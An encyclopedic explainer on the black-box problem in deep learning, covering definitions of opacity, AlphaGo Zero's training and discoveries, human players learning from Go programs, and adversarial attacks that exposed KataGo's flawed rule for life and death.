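# The Black-Box Problem in Deep Learning and Why Learned Rules Are Hard to Explain

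## What a neural network is and what makes it a black box

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function that turns one list of numbers into another through many small, simple steps. The input list may stand for the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and the output list for the chance that the photograph shows a cat, a dog or a horse. A large set of adjustable numbers determines what a particular network computes. A training procedure, rather than a person, normally sets these numbers. It runs the network on examples, measures how far the outputs are from the right ones, and adjusts the numbers slightly until the outputs improve. Deep learning, the branch of machine learning that stacks many such steps, underlies present-day image recognition, machine translation, chatbots and the strongest game-playing programs.

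The black-box problem is the difficulty of explaining why a neural network gives the outputs it does. In engineering, a black box is usually a device whose inner parts are hidden. A neural network can be a black box even when its parts are visible, because its owner can print out every number in it and still be unable to state the rule they jointly carry out. Philosophers and computer scientists call this condition opacity.

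### How a network computes

The basic part of a neural network is the unit, which many authors call a neuron because it loosely resembles a brain cell. A unit takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, and adds up the products along with a constant called the bias. It then applies a fixed activation function to the sum. A very common activation function gives zero if the sum is negative and otherwise leaves it unchanged. The result is the unit's activation. After training, the weights and biases stay the same, while the activations change with every input.

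Units are arranged in layers. The first layer takes the input, the next takes the activations of the first, and so on up to the output. The layers in between are called hidden layers only because their values are part of neither the input nor the output. Without a nonlinear activation function between layers, a hundred layers could compute only what one layer can, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum.

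A network with nine adjustable numbers is enough to see this at work. Take two switches, x₁ and x₂, each either off (0) or on (1), and ask for an output of 1 when one or the other is on but not both. Logicians call this "exclusive or". No single weighted sum can manage it: switching on x₁ alone would have to raise the output by 1, switching on x₂ alone would have to do the same, and both together would then raise it by 2, when the task requires 0. Two hidden units, A and B, solve the problem:

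A = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

B = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

output = A − 2B

The nine numbers are the four weights from the switches to A and B (all 1), the biases of A and B (0 and −1), the two weights into the output (1 and −2), and the output's bias (0).

| x₁ | x₂ | A | B | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Anyone who can follow the arithmetic can read the rule from the weights. A counts the switches that are on. B stays at zero unless both are on, because its bias of −1 cancels a single switch. The output is A's count, minus 2 when both switches are on.

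A different set of nine numbers produces the same output column. Let A be max(0, x₁ − x₂), let B be max(0, x₂ − x₁), and add the two. A responds when the first switch is on and the second is off, B responds in the reverse case, and nothing in the network counts the switches. As long as each switch is either on or off, no experiment that only sets inputs and observes outputs can distinguish the two networks. A learned rule therefore involves both a mapping from inputs to outputs and a computation that carries it out, and a complete record of the mapping does not determine the computation.

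### How training sets the numbers

A person with a pencil can find the nine numbers above. For larger tasks nobody can, and engineers leave the job to gradient descent. They begin with random weights and choose a loss function, which measures how wrong an output is (often the squared difference between the output and the right answer). For each weight, the procedure works out a slope: how much the loss would rise if that weight went up a little. It then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, give the standard update, which in words is

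new weight = old weight − ε × slope of the loss for that weight

where ε, the learning rate, is a small number that the engineers pick in advance.

Suppose we apply one step of this procedure to the small network when eight of its nine numbers are right and only the weight from B to the output is wrong, at −1 instead of −2. With both switches on, the output is 2 − 1 = 1. It should be 0, so the squared error is 1. The slope for the faulty weight is 2, and with a learning rate of 0.01 the weight moves from −1 to −1.02, toward its correct value. But the same step also changes the other eight numbers. The weight from A to the output drops from 1 to 0.96, the weights into A drop to 0.98, the weights into B rise to 1.02, and all three biases shift by 0.02. The step reduces the error by lowering the output from 1 to about 0.76, but most of that drop comes from changing numbers that were already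 correct.

Gradient descent spreads each correction over all the weights that contributed to the output, rather than finding and repairing one faulty part. Later examples push the weights up and down again. After many thousands of steps, the weights fit the examples, but nothing in them shows why any one has its value. Stein and Raidl describe this as feedback, in which the change to each weight depends on the current values of all the others and alters the values on which later changes depend.

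### From nine numbers to billions

A large network runs on the same arithmetic. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, points out that neural networks consist entirely of mathematics and code, so researchers can in principle specify them exactly, which physicists cannot do for a storm or a cell. In practice, networks are hard to predict because they are so complicated. They have millions to trillions of adjustable numbers, in functions nested many layers deep, and are trained on noisy data that fit no clean mathematical assumption.

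A person reading one number per second would finish the small network in nine seconds but would need more than three thousand years for a model with a hundred billion weights. The large model's parts are also harder to interpret. The small network had named inputs, whole-number weights, and hidden units that each did one job we could describe in a phrase. A large network may take raw pixels as inputs, its weights are arbitrary decimals, and its hidden units have no labels. Researchers suspect that many of these units do several unrelated jobs at once.

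Different arrangements of the same weights can produce the same output. In the small network, swapping A and B along with their weights changes nothing in the output. A layer of ten units allows more than 3.5 million such rearrangements. Søgaard's *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks* uses a count of this kind to show that it can be hard even to decide whether two networks have learned the same function.

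In older artificial intelligence programs, people wrote the rules. MYCIN, a Stanford program of the 1970s that advised on bacterial infections, applied several hundred if-then rules that its builders had drawn up with physicians. When a doctor asked why it needed a certain test result, it could display the rule it was using. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, scored positions with a formula that combined many features, such as king safety and pawn structure, which its engineers had chosen with the help of grandmasters. Automatic tuning adjusted some of the formula's values, but each feature had a meaning before the machine used it. Nobody supplied such a list of features to AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself.

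Conventional programs can also be hard to explain. Deep Blue examined more than a hundred million positions a second, so no person could have retraced the search behind a single move. Its engineers could say what they had designed it to look for, but often could not say why it chose one move over another without running it again. Whether Deep Blue counts as a black box depends on what opacity means.

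### What opacity means

Most later writers start from a definition of opacity from the philosophy of computer simulation. Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, calls a process epistemically opaque relative to a person X at a time t when X "does not know at t all of the epistemically relevant elements of the process". "Epistemically relevant" means, roughly, relevant to knowing whether and why the result holds. The process is *essentially* opaque to X when X's nature makes it impossible for X to know all those elements. Humphreys had in mind computations too fast and too long for any person or group to check step by step. He dates this situation to the 1940s, when electronic computers first automated the path from a theory to its application.

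On this definition, a process is opaque to a particular person at a particular time. Greif notes in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency* that people differ in what they know about a system and what they want from it, so an element that is relevant to one person can be trivial to another. Humphreys gives the example of a step in a mathematical proof that one reader needs to see and another would skip. A March 2026 post on the academic blog Crooked Timber describes opacity as the inability to survey the steps between input and output in time for the person who has to decide. The post adds that human minds are often opaque to one another in this sense, and that physicists used simulations they could not follow long before anyone worried about neural networks.

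The definition is too easy to satisfy for present purposes. A process is opaque to anyone who lacks one relevant element, whether that is a trade secret, a piece of algebra they never learned, or a pattern spread over a billion weights. Jenna Burrell separated these sources of opacity in a 2016 article that has become a standard reference. As DataEthics reported at the time, two of her kinds are intentional secrecy by companies or states and technical illiteracy. The third comes from the scale of machine-learning systems and the form of their computation. Greif cites her for the point that what suits mathematical optimisation conflicts with what suits a human reader. The blog essay *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor* fairly complains that Burrell never defines the core notion, and identifies her third kind as a variant of the opacity Humphreys describes.

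Her division is useful because the remedies differ. Disclosure ends secrecy, and schooling or a hired expert ends illiteracy, but these remedies do little about a rule that nobody can state. From here on, "opacity" means this third condition, and "secrecy" means the withholding of code, weights or data.

The philosopher Florian Boge divides the third condition again, into h-opacity and w-opacity. H-opacity (h for "how") concerns how a network changes its own function in response to data, and w-opacity (w for "what") concerns what it has learned by the end. If a network detects a disease in X-ray images, a complete log of its training would record how each weight changed, but a reader could not tell from it whether the network responds to the lesion, the patient's age or the make of the scanner. Greif notes that the two conditions often occur together but that neither implies the other.

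Stein and Raidl make a similar distinction with plainer names. *Prediction opacity* means not knowing which patterns in the world the trained network has encoded, and therefore why it makes its predictions. *Learning opacity* means not understanding how the weights evolved during training and why training behaved as it did, such as why it converged quickly or slowly, or why a network that had fitted its training data almost perfectly still did well on new data. Most research on explaining AI addresses prediction opacity. Learning opacity has drawn much less philosophical attention, although it affects even the engineers who run the training and can see every number in it.

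### Which properties of a network cause opacity

Deep networks differ from simple statistical models in several ways, and authors disagree about which ones make them opaque. Søgaard tries to settle this by testing each difference separately, starting from two definitions of opacity. A network is *inference-opaque* when experts who inspect it cannot say why, in general, it predicts a certain output from a certain input. It is *training-opaque* when they cannot say how its parameters (the weights and biases) resulted from its training data. These correspond to two ways a doctor can justify a diagnosis, by pointing to a patch on the X-ray or to earlier patients with the same symptoms.

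His test uses John Stuart Mill's method of difference. He takes a model that everybody agrees is easy to understand, adds one suspect property, and checks whether the model becomes opaque. His easy models are small decision trees, which are nested if-else questions, and small Naive Bayes classifiers, which weigh the evidence from each input separately and add it up.

| Property | What it means | Enough for inference-opacity? | Enough for training-opacity? |
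|---|---|---|---|
| Size | very many parameters | yes | no |
| Continuity | values on a continuous scale | no | no |
| Nonlinearity | outputs not proportional to inputs | no | no |
| Instrumentality | inner parts with no assigned meaning | no | no |
| Incrementality | training in small batches whose order matters | no | yes |

Continuity does not explain opacity, because Naive Bayes also works with probabilities and small versions are easy to understand. Nonlinearity does not explain it either, because decision trees are nonlinear and can still be easy to follow. One of Søgaard's examples assigns 1 to red cylinders and blue boxes, and 0 to red boxes and blue cylinders. With "blue" and "cylinder" as the two switches, this is the same rule as that of the nine-number network. He rejects instrumentality as an explanation by comparing a hidden unit to a compound quantity such as mass, which stands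 in for volume times density and is not confusing. Incrementality cannot cause inference-opacity, since randomly drawn starting weights could in principle give an untrained network identical to a trained one, and the two would be equally easy or hard to read. Incrementality does cause training-opacity, unless the training method guarantees the same result whatever the order of the data.

That leaves size as the source of inference-opacity, and Søgaard hypothesizes that no small model is inference-opaque. If he is right, rounding a network's weights to a few values or replacing its nonlinear functions with linear ones does little to reduce this opacity. Some methods can remove 95% of the weights with only a small loss in performance, but a network that starts with a million weights still has 50,000.

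The nine-number network supports Søgaard. It has a nonlinear activation function and hidden units that need no meaning assigned beforehand, yet its rule is still readable. But "size" seems to need a closer definition than he gives it. A formula with a million weights, all equal to 1, has a million parameters, yet its rule is just to add up the inputs. A large number of parameters therefore makes a rule hard to understand only when no shorter description can replace them. Søgaard comes close to saying this. His case for size rests on problems with no sparse solution, meaning no solution that depends mainly on a few variables, and he accepts that a much smaller model can often summarise the behaviour of a very large one.

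The other example concerns small models. Stein and Raidl discuss the logistic map, a formula from population biology that repeatedly replaces a number x between 0 and 1 with 4x(1 − x). Starting from 0.51, ten rounds lead to about 0.53. Starting from 0.52, they lead to about 0.996. The rule is easy to learn, but over many rounds it is hard to say why two nearby starting points end so far apart except by running the steps. Søgaard's reply, which he makes about long chains of activation functions, is that having many steps is a form of size. That is reasonable, but it makes his hypothesis closer to a definition, in which "small" means "short enough for a person to follow from end to end".

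Deep networks have all five properties together, and one could object that the combination makes them hard to explain. Søgaard answers that some networks lack one or another of the properties. He adds that other learning methods, such as certain random forests (large sets of decision trees whose predictions are combined by voting), are also large, incremental and built on variables without assigned meaning, yet many researchers consider them readable. This shows that the combination is not unique to neural networks, but it does not rule out that interaction between parts makes a model harder to explain. The discussion of the million-term formula below returns to this point.

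Søgaard disagrees with Stein and Raidl about how far lost records explain the opacity of training. Søgaard considers even a network with two parameters training-opaque, because engineers do not usually record the order of the training data. He argues that what led a network to its function is inaccessible "in the absence of the training history, but not in its presence", so on his account much of training-opacity comes from lost records. Stein and Raidl hold that complete records would not be enough. They cite experiments in which changing a single parameter in how the starting weights were drawn determined whether training converged, and a case in which an invisible change to one training image flipped the predictions on 16 of 30 test images. An engineer with full access could replay either run exactly but could not have predicted its outcome.

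Their argument is stronger if understanding means the ability to predict. It has weaknesses, which they partly admit. The experiments on starting weights changed how those weights were drawn, and it is debatable whether that is a "small" change. They also leave open whether sensitivity to the training data prevents general explanations of learning, because they found no study that had tested this. Their closing suggestion that some opacity may be impossible to remove is a conjecture.

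### Four cases

The nine-number network is not opaque on Humphreys's definition to a reader who has followed the arithmetic, because that reader knows everything relevant about it. It is opaque to someone who has never met a weighted sum, but this is what Burrell calls technical illiteracy, and ten minutes of teaching would fix it. If gradient descent had produced the numbers and nobody had kept the data, the network would be training-opaque in Søgaard's sense, even though its rule would still be easy to read.

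Outsiders can reach some models only through a company's interface. They send in text and receive text, while the weights stay on the company's servers. Under Humphreys's definition, the process is opaque to them. Burrell's division is more useful here because it helps show what would change if the company published everything. If the model were the nine-number network, outsiders could soon work out its rule. If it were a large language model, they would be where the company's own engineers already are, with all the numbers but not the rule. The distinction matters wherever the law entitles someone to reasons, because an order to disclose can end secrecy without reducing opacity.

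A linear formula with a million terms multiplies each input by its weight and adds up the results. Søgaard counts such a model as inference-opaque. Its output for a short film review can be explained by saying that four positive words outweighed two negative ones, but as reviews grow longer, the list of contributing words becomes too long for anyone to remember. The philosopher John Zerilli holds that a large linear model remains intelligible, because a person can inspect it piece by piece, but is no longer fathomable, because nobody can take it in at once. Søgaard objects that linearity cannot be what makes a model intelligible, since small nonlinear trees are easy to read.

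The objection is sound, but Zerilli's distinction captures something that Søgaard's single definition misses. In the linear formula, a person can read one weight to find exactly how the output would change if an input went up by one. The nine-number network has no such single answer, because the effect of each input depends on the other. Turning on x₁ raises the output by 1 if x₂ is off and lowers it by 1 if x₂ is on. These exceptions fit into a sentence when there are two inputs, but not when thousands interact. The reader of a deep network, which is already too large to grasp as a whole, therefore can't understand it one input at a time either.

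Large programs written by people can also be opaque. No single engineer knows every line of an operating system or a climate model, so such programs are opaque to each of their authors on Humphreys's definition. He regards this opacity as essential in simulations, a result of human limits. *Epistemic opacity, confirmation holism and technical debt* disagrees, and attributes the opacity of simulation software to developers who neglected good engineering practice and let the code become unmaintainable. Where poor practice is the cause, tidier code and better documentation would fix the problem. This explanation does not apply to trained networks. Somebody once had a reason for each line of a hand-written program, even if it has since been lost, but training sets a network's weights by following the slope of a loss function, so there was never a reason of that kind to document. This fits the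 claim of Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, that some opacity in simulation and machine learning does not come from the limits of the person looking, although a network's opacity still becomes apparent only when a person tries to read it.

### Transparency, interpretability, explanation and understanding

Writers on this subject often use these four words as if they were interchangeable, and a good deal of confusion follows.

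In everyday and political use, transparency means disclosure, and a company that publishes its network's weights is transparent in that sense. Humphreys's older and more demanding definition, which Greif quotes, requires that a person be able to break the path from input to output into steps, each acceptable alone and in combination with the rest. Publishing the weights of a large network does little to meet that requirement.

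Interpretability belongs to the form of a model. An interpretable model is simple enough for a person to read its rule directly, as with a short decision tree or the nine-number network. (Mechanistic interpretability, the research field, tries to recover the computation in networks that lack such a form.)

An explanation is an account of a decision, and unlike a weight or a model's form, it can be false. It is faithful if it matches the computation that produced the decision. For example, one version of the small network compares the switches with each other without counting them. The explanation "It counts the switches and outputs 1 when the count is one" is unfaithful to that version, but checking it against the four possible inputs would not reveal the error, because it predicts every output correctly.

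Stein and Raidl use a practical definition of understanding, in which a person understands a system if they can foresee the general effect of a change without exact calculation and can steer the system accordingly. A reader has this kind of understanding of the original small network if they see at once that raising B's bias from −1 to 0 would break its rule, because B would then respond to a single switch. The people who train large networks wrote the training code and can look up any weight, but they still choose the method for setting the starting weights largely by guesswork.

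## AlphaGo Zero and the strategies it taught itself

Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing black and white stones on the crossings of a 19 × 19 grid, each trying to surround more of the board than the other. Connected stones of one colour form a group. A player captures an enemy group and removes it from the board by occupying the last empty point next to it. The game has far too many possible positions for any computer to search them all. For centuries, players relied on memorised patterns, proverbs and trained judgement about the shapes stones form.

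In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, four games to one. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, October 2017) described AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go without any record of human play. The paper sets out the method in detail, and other programmers have since built open-source programs on the same design, so little of the difficulty in understanding these programs comes from secrecy.

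### From the board to a move

AlphaGo Zero's network receives the board as 17 grids of zeros and ones. Eight grids mark the stones of the player to move, in the current position and the seven before it. Eight more do the same for the opponent, and the last shows which colour moves next. The history matters because Go forbids repeating a position, and the colour matters because White receives extra points for moving second. Silver and Hassabis (2017) point out in *AlphaGo Zero* that earlier versions of AlphaGo also took in some features that engineers designed by hand.

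People gave AlphaGo Zero some knowledge: the rules of Go, a method of scoring, a network shaped to fit a square grid, and the fact that rotating or reflecting the board changes nothing important. They gave it no information about which moves or shapes are good. They even left out a rule that every earlier program had, which banned filling in the holes that keep one's own groups alive.

The network computes two outputs at once from the 17 grids. The first is a list of 362 probabilities, one for each of the 361 points on the board and one for passing. The second is a single number v, which predicts the result for the player to move on a scale from −1 (a certain loss) to +1 (a certain win). A v of 0.10 corresponds to a 55% chance of winning. In the larger of the two networks that DeepMind trained, the input passes through 79 layers before it reaches the parts that produce these outputs. The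 layer sizes in the paper imply that this network has roughly 46 million weights.

The program does not simply play the move with the highest probability. It first runs a procedure called Monte Carlo tree search, which tries out continuations and keeps a record of how they went. Each trial, or simulation, starts from the current position and steps forward through moves already in the record. At every position along the way it picks the move with the largest value of

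Q + U, where U = c × P × √(total visits to all moves in this position) / (1 + N)

P is the probability the network gave the move, and N is the number of times the search has tried it. Q is the average v of the positions the search has reached through that move, and c is a constant that sets how widely the search explores. Q favours moves that have turned out well so far, while U favours moves that have a high P and that the search has seldom tried. When a simulation reaches a position that is not yet in the record, the network evaluates it once, and the search includes that value in the average for every move on the path.

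Take a position with three sensible moves and set c to 1. (The paper does not state its value, and the other numbers here are invented too.) After 100 simulations the record might look like this:

| Move | P | N | Q | U | Q + U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 60 | 0.10 | 0.098 | 0.198 |
| B | 0.30 | 30 | 0.08 | 0.097 | 0.177 |
| C | 0.10 | 10 | 0.20 | 0.091 | 0.291 |

For move A, U is 0.60 × 10 / 61, or 0.098. Move C has the highest total, so the next simulation tries C. Suppose it ends in a new position worth 0.31 to the player choosing the move. C's count rises to 11 and its average from 0.20 to 0.21. If the averages then stay the same, C receives most of the later simulations, but A and B still get occasional visits because U grows with the total number of visits. AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations for each move it played in training, which here would give about 1,300 visits to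 C, 210 to A and 90 to B.

For the first 30 moves of a training game, the program chooses each move at random in proportion to these counts, so it would play C about 81% of the time. After that, it plays the most visited move. The search has made C the preferred move, although the network gave it a probability of one in ten.

### How the network learns from its own search

AlphaGo Zero began with random weights and played against itself. For every position it stored the search's final probabilities, written π, and the eventual result z, which is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if not. Gradient descent then adjusted the weights to lower this loss:

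loss = (z − v)² − Σ π log p + 0.0001 × (sum of the squared weights)

The first term measures how far the network's predicted result was from the actual one. The second, a sum over all legal moves, measures how far the network's probabilities p were from those of the search. The third term discourages very large weights. In the example, the network gave A, B and C probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, and the search gave them 0.13, 0.06 and 0.81. The second term is then about 2.00, and it would fall to about 0.60 if the network matched the search. If the network had predicted a result of 0.10 and the player had won, the first term would add 0.81.

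The network therefore learns to predict immediately what the search needed 1,600 simulations to find. A better network makes the next search stronger, which gives the network better moves to imitate. To guard against the network getting worse, a new version had to win more than 55% of 400 games against the best version so far before it could replace that version in generating training games.

The loss has no term for territory, safety or good shape. Anything the network learned about them came from learning to predict winners and the results of its own search, and training did not require it to store that knowledge in a form a Go player would recognise.

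### Results

DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero twice from scratch.

| | Three-day run | Forty-day run |
|---|---|---|
| Games of self-play | 4.9 million | 29 million |
| Training batches of 2,048 positions | 700,000 | 3.1 million |
| Opponent in the final match | AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol | AlphaGo Master, which beat top professionals 60–0 online |
| Score | 100–0 | 89–11 |

The program from the three-day run overtook AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours, although AlphaGo Lee had trained for months and ran on twelve times as many of Google's specialised chips.

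Silver and colleagues rated the program from the longer run on the Elo scale, where a player with a 200-point lead wins about three games in four. With search, it scored 5,185, against 4,858 for AlphaGo Master and 3,739 for AlphaGo Lee. Without search, it always played the move its network rated highest in a single pass, and it scored 3,055, or 2,130 points lower. That is still close to the 3,144 of AlphaGo Fan, an earlier version that used search and had beaten the European champion in 2015.

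DeepMind also trained a network to predict human moves, using amateur games from an online server and the same network design as in the three-day run. On a separate set of professional games, this network predicted the professional's move 54.3% of the time. The self-taught network scored 49.0% after three days of training, and the larger self-taught network scored 51.3% after forty. Yet the self-taught player was beating the human-trained one within 24 hours of training.

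Silver and colleagues infer that AlphaGo Zero may have learned a strategy qualitatively different from human play. The percentages alone are weak evidence for this, because many positions offer several good moves, and a network with an ordinary style can still miss the professional's choice. They do show that a network could play better while matching human moves less often. The paper is inconsistent about which network better predicted the winners of the professional games. According to the text, the human-trained network did better, but in the table it has the larger error, 0.207 against 0.177.

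### What it discovered

Go players call the standard opening exchanges in a corner *joseki*, and professionals have refined them over generations. AlphaGo Zero played five common human joseki during its three days of training, and its preferences changed as it trained. At ten hours it favoured a weak corner move. At 47 hours it most often played an early corner invasion that professionals also play, but it later came to prefer a previously unknown variation.

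After three hours of training, AlphaGo Zero captured stones greedily, as human beginners do. By 19 hours its play showed the basics of keeping groups alive and balancing territory against influence, and by 70 hours it was fighting several connected battles at once.

In the Go sequence called a ladder, one player repeatedly threatens to capture a stone and the other extends it by one each time, so the stones zigzag across the board. The outcome can depend on a single stone on the far side. Human beginners, who can be told the pattern in one sentence and trace it with a finger, learn ladders early, but AlphaGo Zero handled them properly only much later in training. Silver and colleagues call this surprising and do not explain it. A plausible reason is that the result of a ladder becomes clear only at its end, which may be dozens of moves away, and a search guided by a half-trained network would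 seldom get that far.

The paper credits the program with understanding a list of Go concepts, including life and death (whether a group can escape capture). People made that list by looking at the games and naming what they recognised. It describes the program's play in human terms, but does not establish that the network computes anything corresponding to those terms. The KataGo experiments described below test whether a network does so for life and death.

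AlphaGo Lee played "move 37", which astonished Lee Sedol and the commentators, in the second game of the 2016 match. Popular accounts often credit the move to AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind published more than a year later. The AlphaGo of that period trained on human expert games and then through self-play (Silver, 2016). According to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, AlphaGo put the chance of a human playing move 37 at 1 in 10,000. Making that estimate requires a model of human play, which AlphaGo Zero did not have.

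*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* looks for teachable chess concepts in AlphaGo Zero's successor. Its leading example of knowledge that only a machine has is move 37. But AlphaGo had studied human games, so move 37 is not evidence of what a program finds without them. The previously unknown joseki that AlphaGo Zero found are better evidence.

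### What a person can inspect

Suppose a player asks why the program chose move C in the example above. The search record shows that the network at first gave C a probability of 10%. The search then tried C about 1,300 times, and the positions it led to had an average value of 0.21, compared with 0.10 for A. The record also contains the expected continuation, the line of most visited moves after C. The player can also try A on the board instead and see how the program would reply.

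Sometimes this is explanation enough. If A loses a group of stones within six moves, the continuation shows it. But many lines end in a quiet position with nothing captured or settled, which the network values at, say, 0.31. The only complete explanation of why that position is worth 0.31 and not 0.05 is the arithmetic of the network's 79 layers. The program has no statement such as "White's group in the centre is weak" that someone could look up. If a commentator offers one, it is a post-hoc explanation that may or may not be faithful to what the network computed.

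AlphaGo Zero's search is comparatively easy to audit, since each step follows the short formula given above. Most of the opacity lies in the network's two outputs, which the search uses at every new position. Deep Blue, by contrast, scored the final position in each line of play with features its engineers could name.

### What professionals took from the programs

Ke Jie, then the world's top player, said after losing to AlphaGo Master in 2017 that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go". *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* quotes the remark as evidence of the limits of human creativity. Professionals responded by studying, and players now review games and prepare openings with programs similar to AlphaGo Zero, which have been freely available since 2017.

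There is fairly good evidence that this improved human play. *Computers and chess masters*, a review of how computers have changed elite performance, summarises three studies. In one, Choi and colleagues found that the quality of individual Go moves was roughly flat until the first free deep-learning program appeared. It then rose by more than half a percentage point within a year, and levelled off about two points higher in less than two years. Younger players gained much more than older ones.

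Timing alone cannot show that the programs caused the gain. An earlier study by Minkyu Shin and colleagues came closer by using a natural experiment in the Korean army. Players with access to the new programs improved significantly, while comparable players without access did not. In a 2023 paper in PNAS, Shin's team found that after these programs arrived, more novel play was associated with better moves. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* reports the same team's finding that human games from 2018 to 2021 contained markedly more innovation in the opening.

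Human players also began to play more like the programs. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* describes how researchers replayed 300 years of human games and checked how often a program similar to AlphaGo Zero would have chosen the same move. Agreement had been rising slowly for a long time and climbed steeply after 2017. This is compatible with human play becoming more novel, since a move can be new to human Go and still be the program's first choice.

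*AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) measures strategic tension, or how far the unsettled parts of a board depend on one another, in professional games from 1980 to 2026. Tension peaked in 2016–2019 and has stayed high since, but the rise began after 2008, when programs were much weaker. Professionals did not copy the tournament engines' surface habits of playing nearer the edge and farther from the previous move. If anything, they shifted slightly the other way. Human error rates still climb as fights accumulate, while the engines' stay low. One reservation is that the measure relies on a neural network's forecasts of who will own each point, although the team checked those forecasts against a second program.

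A match in July 2026 shows what human players can achieve by learning from AI. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat the program KataGo two games to one with a two-stone head start, worth about 18 points. In the second game, they played an intricate corner sequence from the AI era. Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match* reports that Shin got through more than 50 moves of it without error, which settled a quarter of the board. Park Jung-sang, a professional who commentated on the match, said in The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) that without ten years of learning from AI, a human would have struggled even with a three-stone head start.

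None of this required the programs to explain their moves. A player can memorise a sequence, test each deviation against the program, see that it leads to a worse position, and in time form an idea of why the sequence works. That idea can be sound Go and help the player win games without matching anything the network computes.

### Beating a superhuman program with bad Go

KataGo, an open-source program by the American computer scientist David Wu, uses AlphaGo Zero's basic method with refinements that let it train with far less computation. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained another program, the adversary, solely to beat one fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could not read the weights of KataGo's network, but it could query the network about any position and did so during its own search to predict KataGo's replies.

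Wang and colleagues' first successful adversary exploited a scoring convention. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, by leading it to pass too early and lose on points. A simple rule against early passing stopped this attack completely. Wang and colleagues then trained a new adversary against the repaired program and found a much deeper fault. The new adversary led KataGo to build a large ring of stones around a small enemy group, then surrounded the ring from outside and captured it all. Human players see this danger in time to save the ring. KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often fell sharply only one move before the capture.

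This adversary plays terrible Go and loses to amateurs. Yet it won 97% of games against KataGo running 4,096 simulations per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best humans. When KataGo ran ten million simulations per move, which takes over an hour on good home hardware, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games.

People can carry out the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, learned it from the game records and, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. The attack worked even when the bot started with nine extra stones, an advantage that would let a professional beat practically anyone. Other players have since used it against several other leading programs.

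In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting a small share of its training games from ring positions. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but versions retrained against the improved networks still won. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence on later networks, along with two defences of their own. In the first, attacker and defender took turns training against each other for nine rounds. The second replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up a representation of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The May 2023 result below comes from Wang and colleagues, and the others come from Tseng and colleagues.

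| Defended network | Attack | Simulations per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | ring | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "gift" | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | ring with a small group inside | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | ring | 65,536 | 78% |

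In the "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and then cannot recapture because of the rule against repeating positions. The defences did make attacks harder. After the nine rounds, one fresh adversary won 81% of games at 512 simulations but only 4% at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any single fixed attack takes little compute, but they could not produce a network that withstood new variants of the same attack. To a person, the variants differ only slightly and are equally easy to answer, but a network trained on some of them still failed on the next.

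KataGo's rule for life and death differed from the human one, though anyone watching its ordinary games would have assumed that it had learned what every club player knows, that a group lives or dies by the same principle whatever its shape. As with the two nine-number networks, different computations can produce the same outputs. This is a problem for anyone who would trust a system on its record alone. Nobody can check every Go position, and KataGo's rule agreed with the human one closely enough that, as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the difference in the years that enthusiasts and professionals had used the program.

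Wang and colleagues expected some weaknesses, since perfect play is out of reach in Go, and they allow that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. But this weakness is in a basic skill, and amateurs do not share it. That makes it hard to describe as a small gap in an otherwise human understanding of the game, and it is better seen as evidence that the network had a different rule all along.

Nobody has yet stated what that rule is. KataGo's developer suggested that convolutional networks learn to judge a group's safety by a local method, which breaks down on large groups. The vision transformer, which was a test of this explanation, failed in the same way, so convolution cannot be the whole cause. Tseng and colleagues now suspect self-play, in which a program only faces an opponent with its own blind spots. Wang and colleagues compared KataGo's activations on two positions that differed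 by a single stone, one with a complete ring and one with a broken ring. The activations were similar up to layer 25 and then diverged sharply in a few channels of layer 26. Training on ring positions changed those same channels. This gives the fault a rough location in the network, but what the channels compute is still unknown.

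## Whether people can learn a machine's concepts

Even if somebody worked out KataGo's rule for life and death, they would still have to explain it using concepts the listener has. "That group is dead because it has one eye" only helps a student who knows that an eye is an empty point enclosed by a group. A program that learns by self-play, as AlphaGo Zero did, learns without human terms, so it may use concepts that no person has a word for.

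A machine's use of a concept that people lack need not be a serious problem, because people learn new concepts all the time. A concept that nobody could learn would be more worrying, perhaps one that combines too many things for a person to hold in memory. Arbesman, in *‘Naches’ for our Machines*, believes that human brains have profound limits in understanding some kinds of complexity, though he doubts that people are surrounded by such things yet. Teaching someone a concept shows that it can be learned, but it is hard to establish that a concept can't be, because even many failed lessons may only reflect poor teaching.

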